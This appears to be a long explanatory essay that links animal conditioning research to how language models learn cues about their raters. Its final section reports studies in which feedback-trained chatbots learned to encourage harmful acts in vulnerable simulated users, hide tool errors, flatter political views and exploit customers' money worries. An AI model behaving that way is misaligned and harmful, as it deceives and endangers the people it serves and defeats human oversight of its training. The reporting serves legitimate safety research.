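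By analogy, the order in which a model sees essays and names may matter less than whether it ever has to predict the reward from one of them alone. A model might ignore names as long as the content is enough to predict the reward, then come to rely on them after a run of episodes in which only the name predicts it.

### Cues that add nothing

The birds that began with single training had little reason to learn about the added elements, because they could already tell from the old ones when pecking would be reinforced. Kamin (1969) had found the same effect, called blocking, in rats. He paired a sound with a shock, then paired the combined sound and light with the same shock. These rats learned very little about the light, while rats that received the sound and light together from the start learned much more.

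The Rescorla–Wagner equation explains this. If αβ is 0.2 for both cues and λ is 1, the sound has a strength of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, after ten trials alone. When the light is added, the two cues share the remaining 0.11 equally, so the light ends up with about 0.05. Without the earlier training, it would have ended up with 0.5. Kamin also made the shock stronger when he introduced the light, and the light then gained substantial control.

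This suggests how raters' names might have little influence on a model at first and gain it later. Suppose a model learns that candour is rewarded before anyone adds names to the prompts. As long as the named raters all reward candour, their names add no information about reward and should gain little control. Once B starts to reward agreeable answers, the model's expectations are wrong, and the names can help predict which answers will be rewarded.

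*The fate of redundant cues* (Jones and Pearce, 2014) describes an experiment by Wagner, Logan and colleagues that more closely resembles the case of raters who disagree. Rats met an element X together with either A or B. In one group, the outcome always followed A with X and never followed B with X. In the other group, it followed both pairs half the time. X came before the outcome equally often in the two groups, but it controlled behaviour less in the first, where A and B perfectly predicted whether the outcome would follow.

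In this analogy, X is the essay, A and B are the raters' names, and the outcome is a reward for candour. The first group then corresponds to raters who consistently disagree, and the second to raters who each reward candour at random half the time. If the analogy holds, consistent disagreement should both teach the learner about the names and weaken the control the essay had.

The Rescorla–Wagner equation predicts this result only if reward changes strengths faster than non-reward does. With equal learning rates for the two, X ends up with an average strength of 1/3 in both groups. If the rate for reward is twice the rate for non-reward, X ends up with an average of 4/9 in the second group and still 1/3 in the first.

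Jones and Pearce then tested a case that the equation predicts wrongly. Their rats received sugar water after A, after A with X and after B with Y, but nothing after C with Y. The equation gives a blocked cue such as X almost no strength, while Y should keep about 1/3. They gave X and Y equal exposure and counted how often the rats checked the feeder during each cue. In the first test, the 22 rats that kept responding checked more during X than during Y (p = 0.002). The second test showed no difference, but the rats still checked more during X across the two tests combined (p = 0.03). So a redundant cue can keep more influence than one that is rewarded alongside some cues but not others. A familiar rater's name might likewise have some influence on a model even where the model never needed it.

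### How often each element pays

Elements can also differ in how often attending to them leads to reinforcement. Shahan and Podlesnik (2006) showed pigeons a line on a coloured background, then had them identify either the colour or the line's orientation from two options. When correct colour choices produced food more often, the birds became more accurate about colour and less accurate about orientation. This pattern resembles the matching law, which relates how animals divide their behaviour to how reinforcement is divided.

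In a later experiment, researchers trained six pigeons on each element separately. The birds learned to choose a left or right key after seeing a colour, and to do the same after seeing a white light that flashed quickly or slowly. In one condition, correct choices earned food with a probability of 0.2 after colours and 0.8 after flashes, and in another the probabilities were reversed. When the researchers showed a colour and a flashing light side by side, all six birds tended to peck more at whichever kind had the higher probability of food.

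If this carries over, learners should attend more to names when a larger share of rewards depends on knowing the rater. A rare dissenting rater would therefore do little to reinforce reading names.

### Elements that call for different responses

An experimenter can test which part of a compound cue is in control by combining stimuli that control incompatible responses, as Ray did in 1969. If an animal has learned to go left for red and right for a fast flash, its choice when the two appear together should show which one is in control.

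A learner's final choice doesn't always show which part of a compound cue it attended to. On some test trials, the colours and flashes conflicted. The six pigeons pecked at the better-rewarded stimulus while both were lit, but then mostly chose the key on the same side, whether or not that stimulus called for it. During training they had got into the habit of pecking one of the upper keys and then the key below it. A model's final answer could mislead a tester in a similar way, for example if the model had learned a stock opening that tends to lead to agreeable answers.

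Reynolds's second experiment in 1961 is more like a situation with two raters. A lamp beside the key showed which rule applied. When the lamp was green, pecks at the triangle were reinforced whatever its background, and when it was yellow, pecks at the red background were reinforced whatever the shape. Pecking a red circle was therefore reinforced under the yellow lamp but not the green one, much as an agreeable answer is rewarded by B but not by A. According to Vila and Monroy, the birds' pecking at colour depended on the yellow lamp and its relative brightness.

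Reynolds returned to conditional tasks in a 1969 experiment. Behaviorist Book Club's *Attention and generalization during a conditional discrimination* concludes from the results that pigeons can master such tasks without shifting attention between the parts of a compound cue.

To solve the lamp problem, a learner needs to represent combinations of elements, such as red under the yellow lamp. Giving each element a strength and adding them up can't work. A triangle on a background other than red is rewarded under the green lamp, and a red circle is rewarded under the yellow lamp. Swapping the lamps removes both rewards. The rewarded and unrewarded pairs contain exactly the same elements, so their strengths must have the same total, but the total should be 2 for the rewarded pair and 0 for the other.

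Only some disagreements between raters have this form. If B always wants agreeable answers, a link between B's name and agreeable answers is enough. But if A rewards accuracy and B rewards brevity, A will reward a long, accurate answer that B won't, and B will reward a short, inaccurate one that A won't. The model then has to use the name to determine which feature of the answer matters, and a value attached to the name itself can't provide that information.

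### Two opposed rules for attention

Rescorla and Wagner didn't specify how salience might change with experience. Two later theories did, and they pull in opposite directions.

Mackintosh (1975) proposed that attention goes to the best predictor. In the version that Pearce and Bouton give, attention to A rises when λ − V_A is smaller than λ − V_X, where V_X is the summed strength of everything else present. It falls when A predicts no better than the rest. Learning then follows

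ΔV_A = α_A β(λ − V_A),

where α_A is the current attention to A. The gap now belongs to A alone, so elements no longer compete for a limited amount of strength. Blocking occurs because the animal stops attending to the cue that tells it nothing new.

Pearce and Hall (1980) thought that animals have little reason to keep studying a cue once they know what follows it. In the simplest form of their theory, attention to a cue equals how surprising the outcome was the last time the cue appeared, |λ − V_T|. A cue with a fully predictable outcome gets no attention for learning, but the animal still responds to it as before.

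Suppose that A and B have both rewarded candour for a long time, and B then starts to reward agreeable answers. The model gives B a candid answer, predicts a reward of 1 and receives 0. Under Pearce and Hall's rule, attention to B's name immediately jumps to 1, while attention to A's name stays at 0 because A's rewards still match the model's predictions. The essay was also present, so it gets attention too. All this attention fades once the model has learned which answers B now rewards.

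Mackintosh's rule predicts slower learning at first. During the years of agreement, the names predicted reward no better than the essays did, so attention to the names should have dropped, and the model would be slow to learn that B had changed. Once B's name predicts the reward better than the essay does, attention to the name should rise and stay high.

Mackintosh's rule and Pearce and Hall's also differ when the rater is hidden. A model that always answers candidly and expects a reward of 1 − q is off by q in most episodes and by 1 − q in the rest. Its average error is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.42 at q = 0.3 and about 0.04 at q = 0.02. At q = 0.3, a learner following Pearce and Hall's rule would keep attending closely to essays that can't resolve its uncertainty. Under Mackintosh's rule, it would have no reason to, since no essay predicts the reward better than anything else.

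One way to test Mackintosh's rule is to change the specific cues but keep the kind of cue that predicts reward. An animal learns that colour predicts reward and line orientation doesn't, then gets new colours and new orientations. If it has learned to attend to colour in general, it should do better when colour still predicts reward than when orientation does. The equivalent for a language model would be to replace A and B with two new raters who also disagree, and see whether it learns to use their names faster than a model trained on raters who agreed.

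Pearce and Bouton cite three studies of this kind that support Mackintosh, but they consider the wider evidence on attention to the best predictor contradictory. Baxter and Gaffan (2006), in *Asymmetry of attentional set in rhesus monkeys learning colour and shape discriminations*, found support in one direction only. Each monkey solved six problems in which the same feature, colour or shape, always mattered, and then three in which the other did. Monkeys that switched from colour to shape learned more slowly after the change, but those that switched from shape to colour did not. A learner's habit of attending to one kind of cue may therefore depend on which kind it is.

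*Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969) fits Mackintosh's rule more easily. Pigeons were exposed to lights and sounds that both varied, and pecking produced food only at one combination. The experimenters then held either the light or the sound at its rewarded value while the other kept varying. The constant element lost much of its control over pecking, although it was present every time the birds got food. Similarly, a long stretch with a single rater could make a model rely less on names.

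Kaye and Pearce (1984) also found evidence for Pearce and Hall's rule. Rats kept turning towards a light that food followed only some of the time, and turned less towards one that food always followed. Neither rule looks secure enough to apply to evaluator cues by itself. Both predict that B's name will attract attention at some point after B starts to disagree, so that is the safer prediction. The rules differ on how soon this happens and how long it lasts.

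### A model of steady attention

Nevin, Davison and Shahan (2005) modeled how reliably an animal attends to a cue once it has learned a matching-to-sample task. In this task, the animal sees a sample, such as a red or green key, and then picks between two comparison stimuli, one of which is correct for that sample. A rater's name could serve as the sample, with the candid and agreeable answers as the comparisons.

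The animal attends to the sample with probability p(A_s) and to the comparisons with probability p(A_c):

p(A_s) = exp[−x / (r_s/r_a)^b]

p(A_c) = exp[−z / (r_c/r_s)^b]

The rate of reinforcement is r_s in the presence of the samples, r_c in the presence of the comparisons and r_a over the whole session. Disruption, including distraction, is x for the samples and z for the comparisons. The exponent b measures how sensitive attention is to relative reinforcement. Attention rises with the relative rate of reinforcement and falls with disruption.

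A second part of the model turns attention into accuracy. Let d_s measure how easily the animal tells the samples apart and d_r how easily it tells which comparison choice produced the food. Each is 1 when the animal can't tell at all and grows without limit. If both correct choices pay equally, an animal that attends to everything is right with probability

D = (d_s d_r + 1) / [(d_s + 1)(d_r + 1)],

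and one that misses the sample or the comparisons is right half the time. Overall accuracy is therefore ½ + p(A_s) p(A_c)(D − ½).

For example, if x = 0.3, z = 0.1, b = 0.5, r_c/r_s = 4, and d_s and d_r are both 99, then D is 0.98. When reinforcement during the samples is four times the session average, p(A_s) is exp(−0.15), or 0.86, p(A_c) is 0.95, and accuracy is 89%. When reinforcement during the samples is only a quarter of the session average, p(A_s) drops to 0.55 and accuracy to 75%, although the animal can tell the samples apart just as well as before.

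Disruption widens the difference. Doubling x lowers accuracy to 84% in the first case and to 64% in the second. Podlesnik, Thrailkill and Shahan (2012) found this pattern in pigeons. When they stopped the food or fed the birds beforehand, accuracy fell more slowly in the setting that had provided more food. It seems reasonable to expect a model to also keep following a name-based rule longer where doing so had been well rewarded, but the equations come from animals and nobody fitted them to raters.

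The model doesn't explain why one of Reynolds's two birds attended to the triangle and the other to the red background. Both cues were on the key at the same times and went with the same food, so their reinforcement rates were identical. Any difference in attention has to come from something else, such as x, and nothing in the model explains why x would favour different cues in different birds.

### Six pigeons with the same training

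Individuals also differed in a larger experiment with more detailed measurements. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, trained six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always indicated the correct category, and each of the other four did so in three patterns out of four. A bird could therefore sort every pattern correctly by using either the one perfect circle or a combination of the imperfect ones.

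All six birds reached 90% correct, but the two fastest took 5 days and the slowest took 36. The experimenters recorded where each bird pecked as it looked at a pattern. They also estimated from its choices how it divided its attention, and summarised the five shares w as

H = −Σ w log w / log 5.

H is 0 when one circle gets all the attention and 1 when all five get equal shares. It would be 0.43 if two circles each got half. One bird scored 0, another 0.22, and the remaining four between 0.49 and 0.87.

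In the most revealing test, the perfect circle indicated one category and most of the other circles indicated the opposite one. The birds followed the perfect circle 76% of the time on average, but few individual birds were near that figure. The two fast learners followed it 94% and 85% of the time, and another bird was close to chance at 53%. The slowest learner followed it only 36% of the time and had never pecked at it during training. That bird was still 90% accurate on the ordinary patterns, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed that it was not relying on the perfect circle.

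Six birds are too few to estimate how common each pattern is, but the results show that learners trained under identical contingencies can score equally well while different elements control their behavior. A developer who trains a model once and finds that it ignores raters' names should be cautious about assuming that a second training run would produce the same result.

Testing may have changed what some birds attended to. Two of them had never pecked at the perfect circle before the first test, which showed it alone on some trials and the imperfect circles alone on others. Both began pecking at it afterwards. The experimenters had rewarded every choice on these trials to avoid teaching the birds the right answer, but seeing the elements separately seems to have been enough to change where these two pecked. Prompts that show a model a rater's name without the usual essay could similarly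 change what the model attends to if training continues after the test.

Castro and colleagues predict that the birds that focused on the perfect circle would have more trouble if it became unreliable and the imperfect circles became reliable. They expect birds with more divided attention to notice a good new predictor sooner. If they are right, a model that has learned to rely entirely on the content of essays would be slow to respond when its raters begin to disagree, and one that had kept some attention on the names would respond sooner.

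## Dividing behaviour between people who reinforce at different rates

When both grandparents are in the room, a child can choose which one to tell a joke to. This is a concurrent schedule, in which the learner has to divide its time and effort between the evaluators. The child can get more laughter by going to the grandparent who laughs more.

### The matching law

Richard Herrnstein described how animals make this division in 1961, after experiments in which pecks produced food. His matching law is

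B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2).

B1 and B2 are the rates of responding to the two alternatives, and R1 and R2 are the rates of reinforcement the learner actually gets from them. A child who gets 80% of the laughs from one grandparent should tell that grandparent 80% of the jokes.

Behaviour often departs from this a little, so William Baum proposed a generalized form in 1974:

log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b.

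Here a is sensitivity, how strongly behaviour follows differences in reinforcement, and b is bias, a preference for one alternative regardless of how often choosing it is reinforced. In strict matching, a and b are both 1. If a is below 1, the learner undermatches, dividing its behaviour more evenly than its reinforcement. If a is negative, it favours the source that reinforces less often. Simon and Baum (2017), in *Allocation of speech in conversation*, give 0.8 as the typical sensitivity in experiments with concurrent schedules. The same equation works with time spent instead of number of responses, which suits conversation better.

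Suppose one adult reinforces a child four times as often as a second adult does, with a = 0.8 and no bias. The ratio of the child's behaviour towards the two adults is then 4^0.8, or about 3.03, so about 75% of it goes to the first adult, compared with 80% under strict matching. If the child were also a little shy of the first adult, with b = 0.5, the ratio would halve and that adult's share would fall to about 60%.

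The poorer source still gets some responses because these experiments mostly use variable-interval schedules, in which a reinforcer becomes available after an unpredictable time and then waits until a response collects it. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* points out that under such schedules it makes sense to try even a much poorer option occasionally. Suppose the poorer adult has a laugh ready every four minutes on average and saves it until the child comes over. A child who visits every four minutes will find a laugh waiting on 63% of visits, or about nine an hour. If the visits are short, the child loses very little by leaving the other adult, whose laughs also wait.

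If each adult instead had a fixed chance of laughing at each joke, the child would do best by always going to the one more likely to laugh, much as the model with two raters at neighbouring desks could take every answer to A.

Matching isn't always the most profitable division. Herrnstein argues in *Rational Choice Theory* that behaviour settles where every alternative in use returns the same average rate of reinforcement, and that in some environments this doesn't earn the most. Suppose an uncle has a treat ready every four minutes and saves it until the child visits, while an aunt gives 20 treats for each hour spent with her. A child who matches spends three quarters of each hour with the uncle and gets about 15 treats from him and 5 from the aunt. That total of 20 is the same as the child would get by staying with the aunt. A child who visited the uncle for six seconds every minute and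 spent the rest of the time with the aunt would get more than 30.

### Conversations with two people who agree at different rates

Conger and Killeen (1974) tested whether people divide their conversation in this way. According to Simon and Baum, each participant joined a 30-minute group discussion with two confederates, who worked for the experimenters but posed as fellow participants. The confederates used signals to time when they agreed with something the participant had said. The signals followed a separate variable-interval schedule for each confederate and came about once a minute in total. The confederates swapped schedules after 15 minutes.

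In the last five minutes of each schedule, the share of talk that participants directed to each confederate roughly tracked that confederate's share of the agreement. In the first five minutes it did not, which is what we would expect if the participants were learning. But the result comes from pooling the data of only five participants. At one signal a minute, each five-minute period contained only about five statements of agreement per person. Four of the five participants also met only one pair of schedules and its reverse, so each supplied just two data points, which a straight line always fits perfectly.

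Later findings conflict with this study's and with each other. Pierce, Epling and Greer (1981) had six people talk for seven one-hour sessions, using a switch to choose which confederate could hear them. The fitted sensitivities ran from −0.49 to 0.37 and were positive for only two people. Borrero, Crisolo and colleagues (2007), in *An Application of the Matching Law to Social Dynamics*, ran a similar discussion with 25 students and found that matching was more likely in the first five minutes than in the last five, the opposite of what Conger and Killeen found.

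In Simon and Baum's own, much more demanding replication, nine German speakers each attended two 90-minute sessions with the same two confederates. Together, the confederates were scheduled to make 15 approving statements every five minutes, and the split between them changed every 15 minutes through six ratios, from 13:2 to 2:13. The participants' talk hardly followed the split. In the pooled data, sensitivity was about 0.2 for talk and 0.1 for gaze. At a ratio of 13:2, participants with a sensitivity of 0.2 would direct 59% of their talk to the more approving confederate, compared with 87% under strict matching.

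The participants instead tended to talk more to whichever confederate talked less, perhaps out of courtesy. The confederates were supposed to talk equally but struggled to. Other researchers have had more trouble controlling a conversation. When Azrin and colleagues (1961) had four trained experimenters say nothing except that they agreed, all 12 of their conversation partners left within ten minutes.

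Even a good match between talk and approval wouldn't prove that people had learned who approved of them more. Simon and Baum suggest that in Conger and Killeen's study, each statement of approval may simply have prompted the participant to look at and talk to the person who made it, an effect they call induction. A participant who always turned to whoever had approved last would, on average, match perfectly without remembering anything about either person. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by bringing everyone back another day and seeing whom the participant addresses before anyone has expressed approval. Redd and Birnbrauer's children passed a test of this kind when they began to play as the contingent adult walked in.

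In one of Simon and Baum's two sessions, the confederates gave approval only while the participant was looking at them. If approval reinforced looking, it should have had more effect in that session, but it didn't. This is evidence against reinforcement in their experiment. It is weaker evidence against reinforcement in Conger and Killeen's, because Simon and Baum never reproduced the matching that Conger and Killeen found.

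The largest study in this literature looks more favourable to the matching law, but part of its result could follow from arithmetic alone. McDowell and Caron (2010) analysed 20-minute conversations between 210 pairs of boys and found that the boys divided their talk between rule-breaking and ordinary subjects much as their partners' positive reactions would predict. McDowell and Caron observed these reactions without controlling them, so the influence could have run either way. Simon and Baum add that if partners reacted positively to the same fraction of both kinds of statement, the ratio of positive reactions would equal the ratio of statements however the boys divided their talk.

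### Children who could join a therapist or play alone

Approval from a stranger may just be a weak reinforcer for adults. Taylor, Tevis and Morris (2026), in *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, changed what the social partner offered. Their seven participants were children aged 3 to 7 with developmental disabilities. Each child could play on either side of a room divided by tape, with toys on both sides and a therapist on one, and so chose between the therapist's company and playing alone. The therapist changed sides every two minutes during an eight-minute session.

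At first, the therapist offered generic comments and praise to a child on the same side. Later, the therapist also offered things that child had picked in an earlier test, such as tickles or being spun around. Taylor and colleagues fitted the equation to five 90-second periods from the last session before this change and five from the first session after it. They used the therapist's time on each side in place of reinforcement.

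| Average across seven children | Generic interaction | Preferred interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, a | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Size of side bias, as log b regardless of direction | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Share of variation the equation explains, R² | 0.16 | 0.43 |

At first, the children paid almost no attention to where the therapist was and favoured one side of the room by roughly 6.5 to 1. With the preferred interactions, that bias fell to about 2 to 1. A sensitivity of 0.37 is still low. If a therapist spent 80% of the time on one side, an unbiased child would spend 63% of the time there.

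These figures depend on very little behaviour. Arthur, who had the highest sensitivity at 0.75, followed the therapist across the room once and then stayed there. His score was high because the therapist was on one side throughout the first period and on the other throughout the last, and these two periods largely determine the slope. A child who crossed once for a different toy could have scored about the same.

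The scores also predicted lasting change poorly. The three children with the highest sensitivities soon went back to spending about as much time with the therapist as before. Three others, whose data came from an earlier study, had sensitivities of only 0.12 to 0.29 but kept up their improvement. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the kind of interaction initially affects a child's choice than that a child has a stable sensitivity to social reinforcement.

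### What changes when the learner picks its evaluator

In a multiple schedule, someone else decides how often each evaluator appears, but in a concurrent schedule the learner's own choices determine how much it learns about each one. A child who stops going to an uncle altogether will never discover that he has become more generous. A learner that divides its behaviour between both evaluators can notice such a change, even if it earns slightly less reinforcement in the short run.

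A learner may also need to learn only whom to address, not how to respond. Conger and Killeen's confederates, for example, both approved of whatever the participant said, but at different rates. If evaluators also contradict each other, the learner's choice of whom to address affects how often it gives each kind of answer. Suppose B reinforces agreeable answers four times as often as A reinforces candid ones, both on variable-interval schedules. A model with a sensitivity of 0.8 that knows what each rater likes would give 75% of its answers to B, all of them agreeable. If A and B then exchanged rates, agreeable answers would drop to 25% of the total, although the model would still give B agreeable answers and A candid ones. A tester who looked only at the overall percentages would think that the model had become more candid.

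Frequent switching can also make a learner look insensitive to the evaluators, because constant alternation divides its behaviour almost equally between them. Since a reinforcer stays available until the learner collects it, one is more likely to be ready at the alternative that the learner has been neglecting. The first response after a switch is therefore reinforced unusually often, and this reinforces switching itself. Experimenters prevent this with a changeover delay, a short period after each switch in which no response is reinforced. Taylor and colleagues didn't use one. Their therapist began interacting as soon as a child crossed over, and they suspect that this contributed to the frequent switching of two of the children.

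### When the evaluators are hard to tell apart

A sensitivity near zero could mean that the learner doesn't care which evaluator it deals with or that it can't tell them apart. The generalized matching law has no separate term for the second possibility. Davison and Tustin added one by joining the law to signal detection theory, for experiments in which one of two stimuli appears on each trial and the learner chooses between two responses. Koß and colleagues call the result the Davison–Tustin law. Applied to the two raters, it becomes

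with A: log(C/G) = a log(R_C/R_G) + log b + log d

with B: log(C/G) = a log(R_C/R_G) + log b − log d.

C and G are the numbers of candid and agreeable answers that a given rater receives. R_C and R_G are the rewards the model has obtained for each kind of answer from both raters combined, and b is now a bias towards candid answers. The new term d is discriminability, which is 1 when the model can't tell the raters apart and grows as they become easier to distinguish. A change in the rewards shifts the answers to both raters in the same direction, while a higher d makes the answers to the two raters differ more.

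The table gives the share of candid answers when a is 0.8 and there is no bias.

| Discriminability, d | Equal rewards: with A | Equal rewards: with B | Candour earns 4 to 1: with A | Candour earns 4 to 1: with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 97% | 23% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 99.7% | 3% |

A tester can recover d from behaviour by dividing the ratio of candid to agreeable answers with A by the same ratio with B and taking the square root. In the middle row this gives 10 in both halves of the table, although the rewards differ. So a model becoming more agreeable after B starts to reward more doesn't alone show that it recognises B. The difference between its answers to A and to B is better evidence.

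Experiments by McCarthy and Davison support the separation. When they kept the ratio of obtained rewards fixed and changed how often each stimulus appeared, the animals' responses to each stimulus stayed about the same. When they changed the reward ratio instead, the responses shifted as the law predicts. However, Koß and colleagues report that the law works well for two distinct stimuli but fails when there are more than two and the categories become more complex, so it may not extend to a large pool of raters.

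In ordinary training, the model's own answers affect the reward ratio. In the original two-rater example, B rates 30% of the episodes and every answer the rater likes earns 1. If d is 1, each extra candid answer increases candour's share of the reward the model has earned, which encourages more candour. With a at 0.8 and no bias, this settles at 97% candid answers with both raters, so B rarely gets an answer it likes. The average reward is 0.69, just under the 0.70 that a model can get without knowing the rater. If d is 10, the model gives A 96% candid answers and B 82% agreeable ones, and its average reward rises to 0.92.

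Simon and Baum's result is more likely due to approval having little effect on the participants than to poor discriminability. The confederates had similar first names and looked and dressed very much alike, but they kept the same seats throughout. The participants also reliably looked more at the one who spoke less, which they could hardly have done if they had been mixing the two up.

Resemblance between reinforcers may still slow learning. *Stimulus Effects on Concurrent Performance in Transition* compared pigeons whose two keys had different colours with pigeons whose keys differed only in position. Each pair of schedules lasted for a five-hour session and a further hour. The colours made the birds more sensitive to the distribution of food in the first hour, but made no detectable difference by the last hours. People who meet two similar evaluators for 15 minutes before the rates change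 may never get past the early stage, when such differences matter most.

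## Chatbots that learned which simulated users could be manipulated

When a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the person who writes the prompt is also the evaluator. The prompt can therefore contain unintended cues about the evaluator, such as tone, worries and earlier conversations, which may help predict what that user will reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that a language model can learn to use such cues. The chatbot in the study gave harmful advice to simulated users who rewarded that advice and sound advice to the rest, even when the first group made up only 2% of the population.

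### From a conversation to a thumbs-up

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked to a batch of simulated users. Another language model then read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the policy's replies from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gave each one.

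The experimenters labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest. A batch of 160 conversations therefore produced 10 good examples and 10 bad ones. They used this method because language models were very bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, as real users do.

They then updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes responses labelled good more likely and responses labelled bad less likely. Unlike the usual procedure with a reward model, KTO doesn't need comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. They had the updated policy talk to the next batch of users and repeated the process until the reward stopped rising.

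Williams and colleagues built four environments.

| Environment | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or theft | Support for doing it | To encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened or talk the user out of booking |
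| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Replies that led the user to try it, since the user then enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The user asks about a contested issue | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, all the users gave feedback of this kind. The policy started out almost harmless, except for some of its action advice, but began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Because every user in an environment rewarded the same thing, training did not reward these policies for telling users apart.

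### When 2% of users reward the opposite answer

For the central experiment, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two types. They call users "gameable" if harmful behaviour can influence them to give positive feedback. In conversations about overspending, they told the rating model that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend and that non-gameable users wanted it to advise against overspending. This is contradictory reinforcement, with gameable users in the role of rater B.

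The policy received the user's message and a set of background notes, but not those instructions. The app presented the notes as its memory of earlier sessions, and they gave the user's name, age, job, history and character traits. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote them to imply that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that non-gameable users made their own decisions. In these notes, one gameable user, an IT manager struggling to give up smoking, "tends to follow suggestions without questioning", while a non-gameable user, a nurse with a lottery habit, is dedicated to patient care.

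The experimenters varied the share of gameable users. Even when that share was 2%, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while responding appropriately to the others. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares.

The two types of user also wrote different messages, so the policy could have been responding to the messages instead of the notes. To illustrate the effect of the traits alone, Williams and colleagues showed one policy, trained with 10% gameable users, the same user twice, changing only the character traits. The user was a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was thinking of taking a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the policy told him to take it. When they described him as willing to examine the effect of his addiction on his family,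 it suggested exercise and meditation. This is the same test as putting A's name and then B's on one essay. The traits had become discriminative stimuli, at least in examples like this one.

That policy also wrote out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes cited the user's dependence on the chatbot as a reason to give that advice. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the change in the advice is stronger evidence than the explanation.

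### Why so small a minority was enough

When 2% of users are gameable, acting on a cue increases the average reward only if the cue's hit rate is more than 49 times its false-alarm rate. The background notes could plausibly be that reliable, because Claude had written opposite traits for the two types of user. The real threshold would differ somewhat, since the ratings ran from 1 to 10 and the formula assumes rewards of 0 and 1.

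A learner can fail to learn a cue that predicts reward if it rarely meets the evaluator the cue identifies. The experimenters' method of selecting conversations probably helped by making gameable users more common in the training data. A batch of 160 conversations with 2% gameable users contains about three of them. If all three gave extreme ratings, they would supply 3 of the 20 training examples, or 15%. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) similarly notes that this selection can bring even an unlikely harmful reply into training if it scores well among 160 candidates.

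The policy also didn't have to learn from scratch what gullibility means, because chat models can already connect a person's weaknesses with ways to persuade them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in models given no further training. The study gave customer-service assistants a hidden instruction to promote the option they would normally advise against. Of 15 models, 12 used customers' distress or money worries to push it. In the nine open models, customers who mentioned financial strain were 10.4 percentage points more likely to have their situation used this way than those who said money was no issue, after subtracting the difference without the instruction. But customers who admitted knowing little about the subject were slightly less likely to have what they said about it used against them than customers who claimed some knowledge.

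### Favourite colours and identical openings

A note that calls a user gullible nearly reveals what that user will reward. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other cues, with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. In one version, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and non-gameable users liked blue. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullible trait. The experimenters suggest that the word "gullible" may make a model more careful at first, so it tries fewer harmful replies.

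In another version, they removed the notes and made the messages hard to tell apart. The policy struggled with only one turn to respond but not with two. Finally, they gave both types of user identical openings, so the policy could only tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with non-gameable users.

That is a hit rate only 3.75 times the false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of each type, following the cue raises the average reward because the ratio exceeds 1. It would stop doing so if gameable users made up less than about 21% of the population, and at 2% it would lower the average reward by 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. The policy would presumably become stricter about whom it treated as gameable, and Williams and colleagues also expect its behaviour to depend on the mix. The 2% result therefore depends on a clear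 cue, and the experiments with subtler cues don't show that it would hold without one.

### Later experiments with other cues

Eshuijs and colleagues extended three of the four environments to 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models with a different method, GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. Half of the users were gameable. In therapy talk, the notes still described the users' character. In action advice and political questions, the model had to infer whether users were gameable from how they wrote, such as how much they seemed to want validation.

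The experimenters measured how much more harmful each model's answers were with gameable users than with other users. This gap tended to be smaller for larger models in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but larger for them in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step to resemble therapy talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to stop larger models from tending to behave worse than smaller ones. Adding explicit character traits made little reliable difference. The results came close to those for therapy talk only once the two types of user also wrote in the same style. The larger models seem to have been more cautious when users showed explicit signs of vulnerability, but they were also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone. This fits the suggestion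 that an arbitrary cue such as a favourite colour can be easier to exploit than the word "gullible".

In therapy talk, two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, so size alone didn't protect the larger models. Safety training probably made harmful replies so rare that GRPO had few to reinforce.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what happens when the cue is missing. The researchers trained Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to improve the emotional reactions of simulated users. In the standard mix, 24.6% of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied that share between 0% and 50%. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the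 wrong.

When training hid the users' goals, the model became more lenient with everyone. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, it told at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong about 3 to 4 points more often. Across the runs with at least the standard share of validation-seekers, this rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, only slightly less than the 13-point rise for those who made no request.

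When training stated each user's goal, the model endorsed at least 96% of posters seeking validation, whether or not they were at fault. It became stricter than before with at-fault posters who had other goals.

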